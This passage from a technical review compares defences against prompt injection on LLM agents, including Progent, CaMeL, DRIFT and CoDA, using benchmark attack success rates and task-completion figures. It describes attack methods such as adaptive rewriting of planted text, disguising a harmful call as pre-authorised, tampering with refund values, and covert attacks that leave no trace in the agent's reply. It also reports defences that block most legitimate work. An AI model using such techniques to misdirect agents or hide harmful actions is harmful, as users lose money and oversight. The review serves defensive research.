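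Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five agent models. On AgentDojo, they used the Banking, Slack and Travel suites, which have 389 attack cases. They left out Workspace because in about half of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, so the search would have had little to learn from. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Family | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
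|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | system | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | system | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | system | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | system | 6.4% | 4.4% |

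PIGuard shows how misleading a test with a fixed attack can be. It deletes sentences that look like instructions, which removed most of the fixed attack's text. But in one of AutoDojo's successful attacks, the planted text looked like an ordinary part of a bill, with an amount due and an account to pay. No sentence read like a command, so PIGuard let everything through and the agent paid the attacker.

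That trick doesn't work against a Progent rule that fixes the recipient. DRIFT also checks tool calls, but it uses a model to screen tool results, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this makes DRIFT, like a filter, easier to attack with subtler wording.

With other agent models, CaMeL failed in at most 7 of the 389 cases, all in the Travel suite. That suite includes the hotel-recommendation attacks, which CaMeL doesn't aim to stop. ROPE's failures were in Slack and Travel, and it stopped every banking attack, fixed or adaptive.

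### What Progent's 7.7% leaves out

AutoDojo scored slightly below the fixed attack against Progent, but the difference is only two cases from single runs, so it doesn't mean that adapting was useless. Ma and colleagues also made AutoDojo return a newly written text even if one of its starting texts worked better. A real attacker could use the better one.

AutoDojo raised the number of successful attacks from 12 to 15 in the Banking suite and from 5 to 9 in Slack, but lowered it from 15 to 6 in Travel. An attacker who used whichever method worked better in each suite would have succeeded in 39 of 389 cases, or 10.0%. The same calculation gives 6.4% for both DRIFT and ROPE. Some of the Travel successes may be hotel recommendations, which Shi and colleagues exclude from their tests.

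Ma and colleagues describe the 7.7% as a lower bound for a different reason. Progent may call its policy model after every step the agent takes, which makes a long search expensive, so they used the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the policy model during the search and switched to GPT-4o to measure the final ASR. AutoDojo therefore chose texts that got past GPT-OSS-120B's rules, and those may not be the texts that work best against GPT-4o's. An attacker who searched against GPT-4o from the start should do at least as well on average.

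AutoDojo made the same substitution for DRIFT, but the filters have no such model, so it attacked them in the same form it later tested. The comparison between Progent and the filters therefore favours Progent by an unknown amount. Correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse the result for PIGuard, where the gap is 20 percentage points.

The search may also have been too short to find Progent's weaknesses. Ma and colleagues varied the search length only against PIGuard, where the ASR was 26.0% after two iterations and 30.8% after twelve. Progent blocks most attempts, so many texts score zero and give the optimiser little information about what to change. Other automated attacks did worse under the same limit, with the best reaching 5.1% against Progent.

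Giving the attacker more information doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues gave the optimiser the reason each attempt had failed and its PIGuard score, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimiser focused on getting past the filter, and the texts it produced were worse at making the agent act.

With some other agent models, AutoDojo clearly did better than the fixed attack against Progent:

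| Agent model | No defence, fixed | No defence, AutoDojo | Progent, fixed | Progent, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

When the attacker adapted to Progent, successful attacks rose from 6 to 14 of 389 with Gemini and from 11 to 18 with DeepSeek. Adapting helped the attacker somewhat, though both rates stayed low. The Claude Haiku results are of little use for judging Progent, because that model rarely followed the planted instructions even without a defence.

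Progent did worse on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o mini, 15.2% of fixed attacks and 12.7% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it. AutoDojo's success rate was 7.7% against DRIFT and 2.9% against ROPE. Progent's policies were also so strict that the agent finished only 6.7% of its tasks when there was no attack.

### A handwritten attack on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published a test in which the attacker knew about the defence but could not learn from failed attempts. The attacker used a single handwritten template that presented the harmful call as a routine step that had already been authorised, to try to get Progent's policy model to add the call to the rules. The test used the same tasks as their fixed-attack test, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B again in both roles, and Progent could widen its rules during the task.

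The ordinary attack had an average ASR of 25.8% without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack had an average ASR of 2.6% with Progent. No attack succeeded in Workspace, and excluding it raises the three averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The ASR again moved in opposite directions in the two suites. Under the adaptive attack, it fell from 10.8% to 4.2% in Slack and rose from 1.9% to 3.7% in Banking. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the Banking increase as within one standard deviation. The 1.8-point increase is larger than the standard deviation of either result (0.7 and 1.3 points), but it amounts to only about four more successes in 216 attempts.

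They suspect that the disguise weakened the attack. Text that makes a harmful call sound routine may make the policy model more likely to allow it, but it also gives the agent a less forceful order. They did not run the adaptive attack against the agent without Progent, which would have tested this. They acknowledge that the 2.6% could therefore reflect a strong defence, a weak attack or both.

The test was also small, and it left out Travel, where the model kept getting stuck in long loops. LaunchSafe has a commercial interest in the result because it builds security products around checks outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues disclose this and call their finding preliminary. The result adds some support for Progent with a much weaker policy model than GPT-4o, but it is little evidence of how Progent would perform against a determined attacker.

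### Stronger attacks that remain untested

Narisetty and colleagues list white-box attacks among the tests still to be done, and nobody appears to have published one against Progent since. A white-box attacker uses a model's gradients to find changes to a text that make a chosen output more likely. Against Progent, the attacker would have to optimise for two outputs at once, the agent's harmful call and a rule that permits it. Such an attack isn't possible on GPT-4o, whose internals are private, but it would be on open-weight models such as Qwen.

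An attacker could also combine knowledge of Progent with a long search. Progent's code is public, so anyone can run a private copy and see every proposed rule, the solver's result for it and the reason for each blocked call. AutoDojo's attacker sees far less. PIGuard's results suggest that extra feedback can mislead a search, but a skilled person might use it better than an automated optimiser did.

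The approver has had even less testing. Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion in their adaptive tests, and Narisetty and colleagues didn't restrict Progent to narrowing updates, so neither group tested monotonic confinement. If the approver rejected every expansion, asking for wider rules should achieve nothing. The attacker would have to exploit the initial policy or trick the policy model into a harmful narrowing. Testing attacks on a human approver would require a study in which real people decide whether to accept a plausible but malicious change.

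### Perfect enforcement with imperfect rules

An attack can succeed because the rules permit too much or because the system fails to enforce them. In *Only What You've Signed Up For* (October 2026), Cardei, Pinto and colleagues separated these two causes in tests of their own system, CoDA.

CoDA works with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On each pass, code removes tool names and sensitive arguments that the policy doesn't allow. The policy lists the permitted tools and specifies which other restrictions apply. CoDA sets the policy before the agent reads any tool results and never revises it, so the attacker has no policy model or approver to deceive.

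Cardei and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. People produced the "oracle" policies by revising a language model's draft over several rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 wrote the others in one attempt, based on the user's request, the tools and the available restrictions. None of the policies depended on which attack would follow.

The attacker ran a genetic search similar to one used by Nasr and colleagues. After each attempt, a critic model used the record of the agent's run to explain why the attack had failed. The search then rewrote the best attack texts using that feedback. The attacker could make up to 100 attempts for each pair of user task and attack goal, but the default limits of eight candidates and six generations would usually end the search sooner.

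With DiffusionGemma as the agent, the attack success rates under adaptive attack were:

| Suite | No policy | Oracle policies | Policies written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0% to 12.5% |
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

A second diffusion model, LLaDA-2 Mini, gave similar results on a smaller sample. No attack got past the oracle policies, but 8.3% to 13.9% of banking attacks succeeded under policies written by a model. With two of the three policy writers, 3.7% of Slack attacks also succeeded.

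With the oracle policies, the attack success rate was zero because the search found no wording that got around CoDA's enforcement. However, Cardei and colleagues refined some of these policies using test results, so people may not be able to write equally good ones for new requests. CoDA also enforces its rules differently from Progent. When Cardei and colleagues applied the oracle policies only to the finished output, which is closer to Progent's check, the attack success rate stayed at zero in three suites and rose to 1.6% in Slack.

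The banking results also show how a fixed attack can hide a loose policy. Only 1.3% to 1.5% of AgentDojo's fixed banking attacks succeeded against the model-written policies, but DiffusionGemma ignored most of these attacks anyway, and only 7.5% succeeded with no policy. The adaptive test used the same policies, so the attacker hadn't loosened them. Relative to the undefended rate, the policies let through about a fifth of the fixed attacks and 12% to 16% of the adaptive ones. They already permitted harmful calls under the fixed attack, but the agent seldom tried to make them.

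A gap in CoDA's rules for banking probably contributed. CoDA can limit a payment's recipient only if the user's request or the account records supply a name or number. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, CoDA has no approved value to enforce, so a policy that allows payments allows them to any recipient. In Travel and Workspace, CoDA instead withholds such actions until it finds a value in an approved source.

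The oracle policies may have closed this gap partly by blocking payments that users wanted. In the banking suite, the agent completed 44.4% of user tasks under attack with those policies, compared with 50.7% to 54.9% with model-written policies.

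## Attacks that stay within permitted actions

Instruction sandboxing blocks calls that the user's request doesn't justify, but it can't stop harm done through a justified call. If a user asks an agent to refund a customer, the policy has to permit a refund. An attacker who gets the agent to refund too much may need no extra permission.

Let *K* be all the calls that could turn out to be the right one, given what the policy's writer knows. A policy that never blocks the right call has to permit all of them:

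*K* ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The policy then permits every harmful call in *K*, however strictly the code enforces the policy. The policy's writer can reduce the number of these calls only by learning more about which call is right, or by accepting a risk of blocking the right one.

In the simplest case, the attacker changes a value. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace dispute over a damaged item. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. Progent could block the larger refund if its policy model had read the record and set a limit. But the policy model may also read the buyer's evidence, which can mislead it as easily as it misleads the agent.

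Other attacks bias a choice between valid options. In another of their cases, a buyer wants a refund because a camera advertised as taking 20 pictures a second takes only 8. The agent has to approve or deny the refund, and the seller plants text in their own evidence to get it denied. Approval and denial are values of the same argument to the same tool, so writing a policy that permits only the right one would require settling the dispute first. The hotel recommendations that Shi and colleagues left out of their AgentDojo results raise the same problem.

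Some attacks involve no harmful tool call to check. If a user asks for the best-rated restaurant in Paris, the agent reads the listings and replies. Planted text can change that reply without triggering any rule, and the user may then book the wrong restaurant. In Ma and colleagues' task list, 13 of the 20 requests in AgentDojo's Travel suite are only for information or recommendations. Shi and colleagues assume that harm takes the form of a malicious tool call, so their threat model doesn't cover misleading answers.

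A permitted read can also leak data. For example, an agent can put the user's bank balance in the address of a web page it opens. A rule can restrict the agent to one site, but this doesn't help if the attacker runs the site the user asked about. Private data can leave in a message the user wanted sent, too. If a software maintainer asks an agent to answer an outside contributor, planted text may lead the agent to include internal details in the answer. The tool and the recipient are correct, and it is hard to write a rule that determines which details belong in the text.

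### Requests that leave the details to outside content

The less a user specifies, the more calls could be the right one. Ma and colleagues, whose AutoDojo benchmark rewrites attacks in response to the defended agent, sorted the user tasks by hand into three groups:

| Type of request | What the user states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fully specified | the action and all its details | change my address to the one given here |
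| parameters left open | the action, but some details are in outside content | pay the bill in this file |
| action left open | only where to find out what to do | do everything on my online to-do list |

The fully specified group also includes questions that need no action, as long as the request itself determines the answer.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rates on AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites were as follows. Each cell gives the rate for the fixed attack, then for AutoDojo:

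| Defence | Fully specified | Parameters left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.3% / 32.3% | 63.9% / 60.5% | 87.5% / 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 17.3% | 0% / 31.1% | 0% / 54.2% |
| Progent | 8.7% / 3.1% | 8.0% / 10.1% | 8.3% / 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% / 3.9% | 3.8% / 8.0% | 0% / 4.2% |
| ROPE | 4.7% / 3.1% | 7.1% / 4.6% | 8.3% / 8.3% |

PIGuard, which deletes sentences that look like instructions, did worst on tasks where the user had not specified the action. In those tasks, the agent is supposed to use outside content to decide what to do, so an attacker can write the harmful step as ordinary data.

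Part of the difference between the groups may come from the suites, because Travel supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified attack cases and attacks succeed less often there anyway. The group with the action left open has only four user tasks and 24 attack cases. The harder AgentDyn benchmark has 12 such tasks. There, the fixed attack succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o mini in 23.6% of cases when the request was fully specified, 58.0% when only the details were left open, and 73.7% when the action was left open. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order of the last two groups was reversed, at 68.3% with only the details open and 57.0% with the action open. The evidence that fully specified requests are safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaving the action open is worse than leaving only the details open.

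Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo at or below 11% in every group for the three main agent models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). With DeepSeek v4 Flash, however, AutoDojo succeeded against Progent in 5 of the 24 cases where the action was open (20.8%).

Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT often permit only read-only tools when the user doesn't specify the action. This blocks the attacker's payment or email, but it may keep the agent from finishing the user's task. For example, the agent can open a to-do list but can't send the messages on it. ROPE instead checks where sensitive values come from.

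Ma and colleagues don't report task completion by group, and it can't be inferred from the AgentDojo totals. Without an attack, GPT-4o mini completed 38 of the 57 user tasks with no defence and 36 with Progent. Only four tasks leave the action open, so the agent could have completed all or none of them in either case.

On AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini with Progent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks, so it failed at least 8 of the 12 delegated tasks, which leave the action open. The fixed attack still succeeded in 19.3% of the cases in that group. With ROPE, the agent completed 26 tasks, compared with 28 when it had no defence, and the ASR on delegated tasks was at most 3.5%, so a defence can evidently keep that rate low without blocking most of an agent's work.

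### Altering the task instead of replacing it

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built a benchmark for what they call task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts the outcome of the user's own task. Most benchmarks instead give the attacker a separate goal, such as stealing the emails in an inbox while the agent summarises them. Their benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: an office assistant, a bot that maintains an open-source project, and an agent that settles marketplace disputes. The attackers are ordinary participants, such as a vendor, an outside contributor or a seller, and they can write only to sources they would normally control.

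The benchmark counts text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if the text contains no instruction. Each user request therefore either fixes the decision or specifies the record or procedure that settles it. In the refund case, the platform's order record settles it. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, the buyer would have been the right source, and the benchmark would have treated a lie about the damage as ordinary misinformation.

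For each harmful outcome, there are up to six ways to mislead the agent. A buyer who wants a larger refund can:

- demand the amount
- cite a false rule
- warn of a false consequence
- claim that a smaller refund isn't possible
- misinterpret a figure the agent can see
- state a false total

After checking the texts, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues kept 1,343 that use one of these approaches and 90 that combine several. They tested five agent models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and versions 4 and 4.5 of Claude Sonnet) and averaged the results:

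| Defence | ASR | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

ARGUS permits a call that changes something only if the request, or content that it doesn't find suspicious, supports the call.

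Progent's 1.6-point reduction is too small to distinguish from no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 0.6. The loss of utility is much clearer, since the agents completed about a fifth fewer tasks when there was no attack.

The results for each setting suggest that even the small reduction came partly from unfinished work:

| Setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | Clean utility, no defence | Clean utility, Progent |
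|---|---|---|---|---|
| office assistant | 14.8% | 6.4% | 92.1% | 43.6% |
| open-source project | 23.4% | 25.1% | 97.4% | 89.7% |
| marketplace | 12.7% | 13.6% | 96.1% | 88.4% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell only for the office assistant, where Progent also more than halved the number of tasks the agents completed. The lower ASR may reflect those unfinished tasks, because an attack that puts a false claim in an email fails if the agent never sends the email.

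The agents' failure to finish office tasks probably also explains why the ASR fell only when the harm was in text the agent wrote, from 19.2% to 14.0%, even though Progent's rules are better at checking amounts and recipients than prose. When the harm was in a structured value, the ASR rose from 15.5% to 16.5%. Most of the office cases involve harmful text, so unfinished office tasks would lower the ASR for harmful text.

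In the logged runs that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues examined, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls attempted by two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conditions on arguments blocked all eight. The list of permitted tools blocked none, because the user's task needed the same tools as the harmful calls.

DRIFT did better because its isolator removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. Adding the plan and the argument checklist to the isolator didn't lower the ASR further and reduced clean utility by about nine points. The isolator works best on text that looks like an instruction. When it ran alone, 2.4% of direct demands succeeded, compared with 12.1% of false statements about the current situation, such as a wrong total.

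Repeating the user's request also lowered the ASR more than Progent did, although adaptive attackers have broken the repetition defence elsewhere. A more detailed prompt, which named the sources to trust in each setting, lowered the ASR to 8.9% with no loss of clean utility. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues warn that this result may overstate how well such prompts work, because the prompt contains the principles they used to build the cases. Still, when the policy has to permit the call, the outcome depends largely on whether the agent trusts the right source.

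They suggest a form of provenance check that accepts each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. CaMeL came close to doing this in their test, because its policies required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Few attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack.

The benchmark doesn't measure how common task tampering is. The harmful outcomes generally need only tools that the user's task requires, so Progent had little chance to block them. Its 15.4% therefore isn't comparable with its 1.0% on AgentDojo. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues also tested their own adaptations of the defences and used each agent model as its own policy model. A stronger policy model might have set tighter limits on amounts and would probably have blocked fewer legitimate calls.

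### When the reply hides the attack

If the limits permit a harmful action, the user may still notice it in the agent's final reply. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful attack covert if the reply gives no sign of it, and overt if it does. Both count equally towards the attack success rate (ASR).

In 2,087 successful attacks on undefended agents, whether the attack was covert or overt depended largely on what the agent did after achieving the attacker's goal. The agent returned to the user's task before replying in 67.7% of covert cases, and replied immediately in 70.9% of overt ones. Agents of this type tend to report what they did last, so finishing the user's task after the attack keeps the attack out of the reply.

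Lee and colleagues then built an attack that directs the agent back to the user's task. They tested it on 949 AgentDojo cases with several defences, including Task Shield, in which a language model judges whether each call contributes to the user's task:

| Agent model | ASR, no defence | Covert, no defence | ASR, Task Shield | Covert, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
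| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, although a fifth still succeeded with Gemini. Of the attacks that succeeded, 74% to 96% were covert, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 80% without a defence. One possible reason is that Task Shield reminds the agent of the user's tasks whenever it flags a step, which may also send the agent back to those tasks before it replies.

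A harmful call that Progent permits could go unnoticed in the same way. Even with manual approval, users are asked only about the policy, so they aren't asked about a harmful call that the current rules allow. Lee and colleagues checked only the final reply, using a language model to judge whether it revealed the attack. A user might still discover a payment later in a bank statement, when it may be too late to reverse.

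### When the hostile text is in the request

Everything so far assumes that the user's request is safe. In a direct attack, a malicious user writes the request, so Progent derives its first policy from the attacker's words. If that user asks the agent to email a customer database to an outside address, the first policy may permit the email because it is part of the requested task. If the task later needs more permissions, the user is the default approver and can grant them.

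Only the fixed generic rules still hold, because the request can't change them. A company can forbid all email to outside addresses, or ban a function that deletes a patient database, and these rules apply to a malicious user as well as to an agent misled by planted text. But someone has to foresee each kind of harm, and each rule also has to suit every legitimate user, so a company whose staff often email customers can't ban outside email.

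An honest user can cause the same problem by pasting hostile text into the request. Suppose a user pastes in a supplier's email and asks the agent to deal with it, but an attacker has changed the account number in the email. The policy model cannot reliably distinguish the user's words from the pasted text, so its first policy may permit a payment to the attacker. Monotonic confinement still holds, but it starts from a policy that the attacker influenced. If the agent had instead found the email in the inbox, the first policy would already have existed, and the solver would have checked any later change.

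Tracking provenance doesn't solve this by itself. ROPE accepts an account number that appears in the user's request, so it would also accept an attacker's number in text the user pasted there. CaMeL's planning model also treats the request as trusted text, so it could write a program that follows the attacker's instructions. An interface could help by keeping pasted text separate and giving it to the agent as if it were a tool result. The policy model could then write the first policy without reading the pasted text.

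Tests of direct attacks show how much these defences depend on an honest user. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared planted text with malicious users on DTap, a platform of simulated workplaces. They didn't test Progent, but they did test DRIFT, which also derives its limits from the request. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, the attack success rates were:

| Type of work | Planted text, no defence | Planted text, DRIFT | Malicious user, no defence | Malicious user, DRIFT |
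|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer records | 86.7% | 33.3% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| workflow | 78.9% | 57.7% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
| code | 89.7% | 20.9% | 95.0% | 90.9% |

On code tasks, DRIFT stopped about three-quarters of the planted-text attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but hardly any of those from malicious users. It did somewhat better against malicious users with two newer models. With Kimi K3, one of the two, malicious users' success rate on code tasks fell from 51.3% to 40.7%. Le and colleagues ran an extra guard that could block unsafe tool calls alongside every defence on DTap, so some of these reductions may have come from the guard.

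They make a related point about GuardAgent, which uses a model to check each action against a safety specification. When a guard checks one action at a time, each step of a harmful request still appears to serve the user's task. With DRIFT or Progent, the request also determines what the agent may do, so the agent can be permitted to carry out the harmful steps in a request because the request includes them.

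Stopping a malicious user requires checking whether the request itself is acceptable. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens requests for unsafe content, reduced the success of direct attacks on the same code tasks to 41.7%. Le and colleagues' own system, which turns past failures into written rules for the agent, reduced it to 24.0%. Both methods again rely on a model's judgment, so a company that can't trust its users would still need generic rules for the actions it can't allow.

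## What the limits cost in finished work, time and approvals

Progent looks cheap on one benchmark and close to unusable on another. Ma and colleagues ran it on both without any attack, and GPT-4o wrote the policies each time. These are the numbers of user tasks that each agent completed:

| Benchmark | Agent model | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, three suites (57 tasks) | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 36 |
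| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 33 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 36 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 44 | 42 |
| | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 51 | 45 |
| AgentDyn (60 tasks) | GPT-4o mini | 28 | 4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 1 |

The Progent paper reports a loss of no more than 7 percentage points of clean utility on AgentDojo. That is true of its three main agent models, but DeepSeek lost 10.6 points. On AgentDyn, clean utility fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini. The same two agents lost only two or three tasks on AgentDojo with the same policy model, so the larger drop must come from AgentDyn's tasks or from how the testers set Progent up for them.

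### Tasks that change while the agent works

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that older benchmarks let defences take a shortcut. If an agent can work out every step from the request, a defence can hold it to that first plan and lose nothing. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that force the agent to replan partway through. Costa and colleagues counted 20 in which the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads.

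All 60 AgentDyn tasks do. There are 20 each for shopping, for managing code on GitHub and for everyday errands. Each one also requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, so a defence that ignores all such instructions will fail. The tasks are longer as well:

| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
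| applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The problem can arise even when a request is precise. Ma and colleagues class 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, but for these, too, a shop can ask for a verification code that the user never mentioned.

This example, built from messages in the shopping suite, shows how Progent could block such a task. A user asks the agent to buy a certain monitor and save the invoice.

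1. The policy model reads the request and permits searching the shop, checking out and saving a file.
2. The agent checks out. The shop replies that it has emailed a one-time code, which it needs before it can confirm the order.
3. The policy model has to decide whether to update the rules before it reads that reply. Its instructions are to answer no when a call carries out part of the task, and checking out does. The rules stay as they are.
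4. The agent tries to open the inbox to get the code. No rule permits the email tool, so Progent blocks the call.

Even if the policy model added the email tool, the task could still fail later. In this suite, the bank requires a separate code for payments over $500, and the shop sends the invoice as an email attachment. The policy model has to add the right permission each time.

### How much work each defence loses

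Li and colleagues ran the defences with twelve agent models. For five of them, these are the tasks completed out of 60 with no attack present:

| Agent model | No defence | Tool filter | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 1 | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 0 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

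None of the twelve models completed a task with CaMeL, because it fixes its program before the agent has seen the instructions it will need. DRIFT, which lets a model approve departures from its plan, preserved more than half of GPT-4o's completed tasks but did worse than Progent with both GPT-5 models. Progent preserved between an eighth and just under half of completed tasks.

The tool filter's list never changes, so comparing it with Progent gives some idea of how much policy updates help. With GPT-4o, Progent did no better than the filter, which suggests that the updates added few of the permissions the tasks needed. The updates helped more with the other four models, but Progent still lost over half of the work.

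Li and colleagues explain that Progent struggles to assign accurate permissions when there are many tools. These errors build up over a long task until the rules block almost every useful tool.

Length alone can't account for the loss, as a rough calculation shows. In the August 2025 tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 74 AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 77 without it, a ratio of 0.96. Suppose every needed call has the same independent chance of being permitted. Going from 3.5 steps to 7.1 would then lower the ratio to

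0.96^(7.1/3.5) ≈ 0.92,

and GPT-4o would keep about 29 of its 32 AgentDyn tasks. It kept 4. For that to happen, Progent would have to block about a quarter of the needed calls, compared with roughly one in a hundred on AgentDojo. Agents can sometimes work around a block, so the true rates will differ, but the gap is too large for length to explain.

The number of tools doesn't explain it well either. The GitHub suite has 34 tools and the everyday suite has 27, with tasks of about the same length. Yet with Progent, 11 of the 12 agents completed at least as many GitHub tasks as everyday ones, even though half of the agents did better on the everyday tasks without a defence. The kind of step probably matters more. In AgentDyn, the need for a tool often becomes clear only from a message that the policy model may never read.

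The set-up may also have contributed to the lost tasks. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues used a generic policy that allowed common read-only tools in advance. If Li and colleagues had no such list for AgentDyn's new tools, the policy model had to allow every inbox search and file read itself. In that case, a hand-written list might recover some of the lost tasks.

More approvals probably wouldn't have helped. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 version of Progent, in which the policy model's updates took effect without anyone's approval. If they ran that version, the needed rules were missing because the policy model didn't generate them, so there would have been no rules for a person to approve.

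These results all come from overlapping teams. The two papers share three authors and report identical clean utility for Progent, suite by suite, on the two models that Ma and colleagues tested, so the figures may come from the same runs. Members of these teams also built DRIFT and ROPE, which compete with Progent. But Zhang, Bertran and colleagues also found a clear loss of clean utility on their task-tampering benchmark.

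Whether such a loss is acceptable depends partly on how often attacks succeed against the agent's model without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no defence, only 5 of AgentDyn's 560 fixed attacks succeeded. Progent reduced that to one, but the number of completed tasks fell from 43 to 10. Attacks that Li and colleagues wrote by hand for these scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time without a defence, compared with 0.9% for the fixed attacks, so the fixed attacks understate what Progent might prevent. Even so, few users would keep a defence that prevents about three-quarters of the tasks their agent would otherwise complete.

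### How far a weak policy model explains the loss

In the LaunchSafe test by Narisetty and colleagues, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. The tasks came from AgentDojo, so AgentDyn's difficulties can't explain the drop. The most likely cause is the policy model, a version of Qwen2.5 with only 7 billion parameters.

Agents complete a lot less work when a weak model writes their policies. In the August 2025 tests, GPT-4o completed 18% fewer AgentDojo tasks with policies written by Qwen2.5 72B than with no defence. LaunchSafe's policy model is about a tenth of that size, so its loss of 40% is plausible.

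The Slack results suggest the same thing. LaunchSafe's agent completed less than half as many Slack tasks with Progent as without it. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o mini completed 16 of the 21 Slack tasks without a defence and 17 with Progent. GPT-4o mini isn't a strong agent either, but GPT-4o wrote its policies. Those runs had no attack, so the comparison is rough.

But the 7B model was also the agent, and a weak agent is worse at finding another way to finish a task after a block. Narisetty and colleagues never replaced one of the two models while keeping the other, so their test can't separate the two effects. Progent didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completed in Banking, so a weak policy model doesn't always lower task completion.

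A stronger policy model would therefore probably remove much of LaunchSafe's loss. The AgentDyn loss is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o wrote the policies in at least Ma and colleagues' runs. Sharma and colleagues found no loss of completed tasks when Sonnet 5, a newer model, wrote the policies, but they tested on AgentDojo's shorter tasks.

### Where the time goes

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that a task took 13.25 seconds with Progent:

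| Part of the work | Seconds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| agent model | 4.50 | 34% |
| writing the first policy | 1.55 | 12% |
| updating the policy | 7.20 | 54% |
| checking calls against the rules | 0.002 | below 0.1% |

The check itself takes almost no time, but the task takes nearly three times as long because a second model must read the agent's calls and results and write rules. With updates off, the total would be about 6 seconds, but GPT-4o completed six fewer AgentDojo tasks that way. These timings predate the solver's check on updates and leave out any wait for a person's approval, which could easily take longer than everything else combined.

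LaunchSafe's count is much higher, at about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues put this down to writing the policy and updating it after each tool call, but Progent's design doesn't add that many calls by itself. Suppose the agent makes *n* tool calls, one at a time. Without a defence, it needs *n* + 1 model calls, including the final answer. Progent adds one for the first policy. For each tool call, it adds one to decide on an update and at most one to revise the rules. The ratio is therefore at most

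(3*n* + 2) / (*n* + 1),

which is always below 3. To reach 15, the defended agent must have made many more tool calls than the undefended one, or Progent must have called the policy model repeatedly for the same update. Either could happen with a 7B model that keeps running into blocks or writes malformed rules. With a stronger model, the ratio should be closer to three.

### What an approval asks of the user

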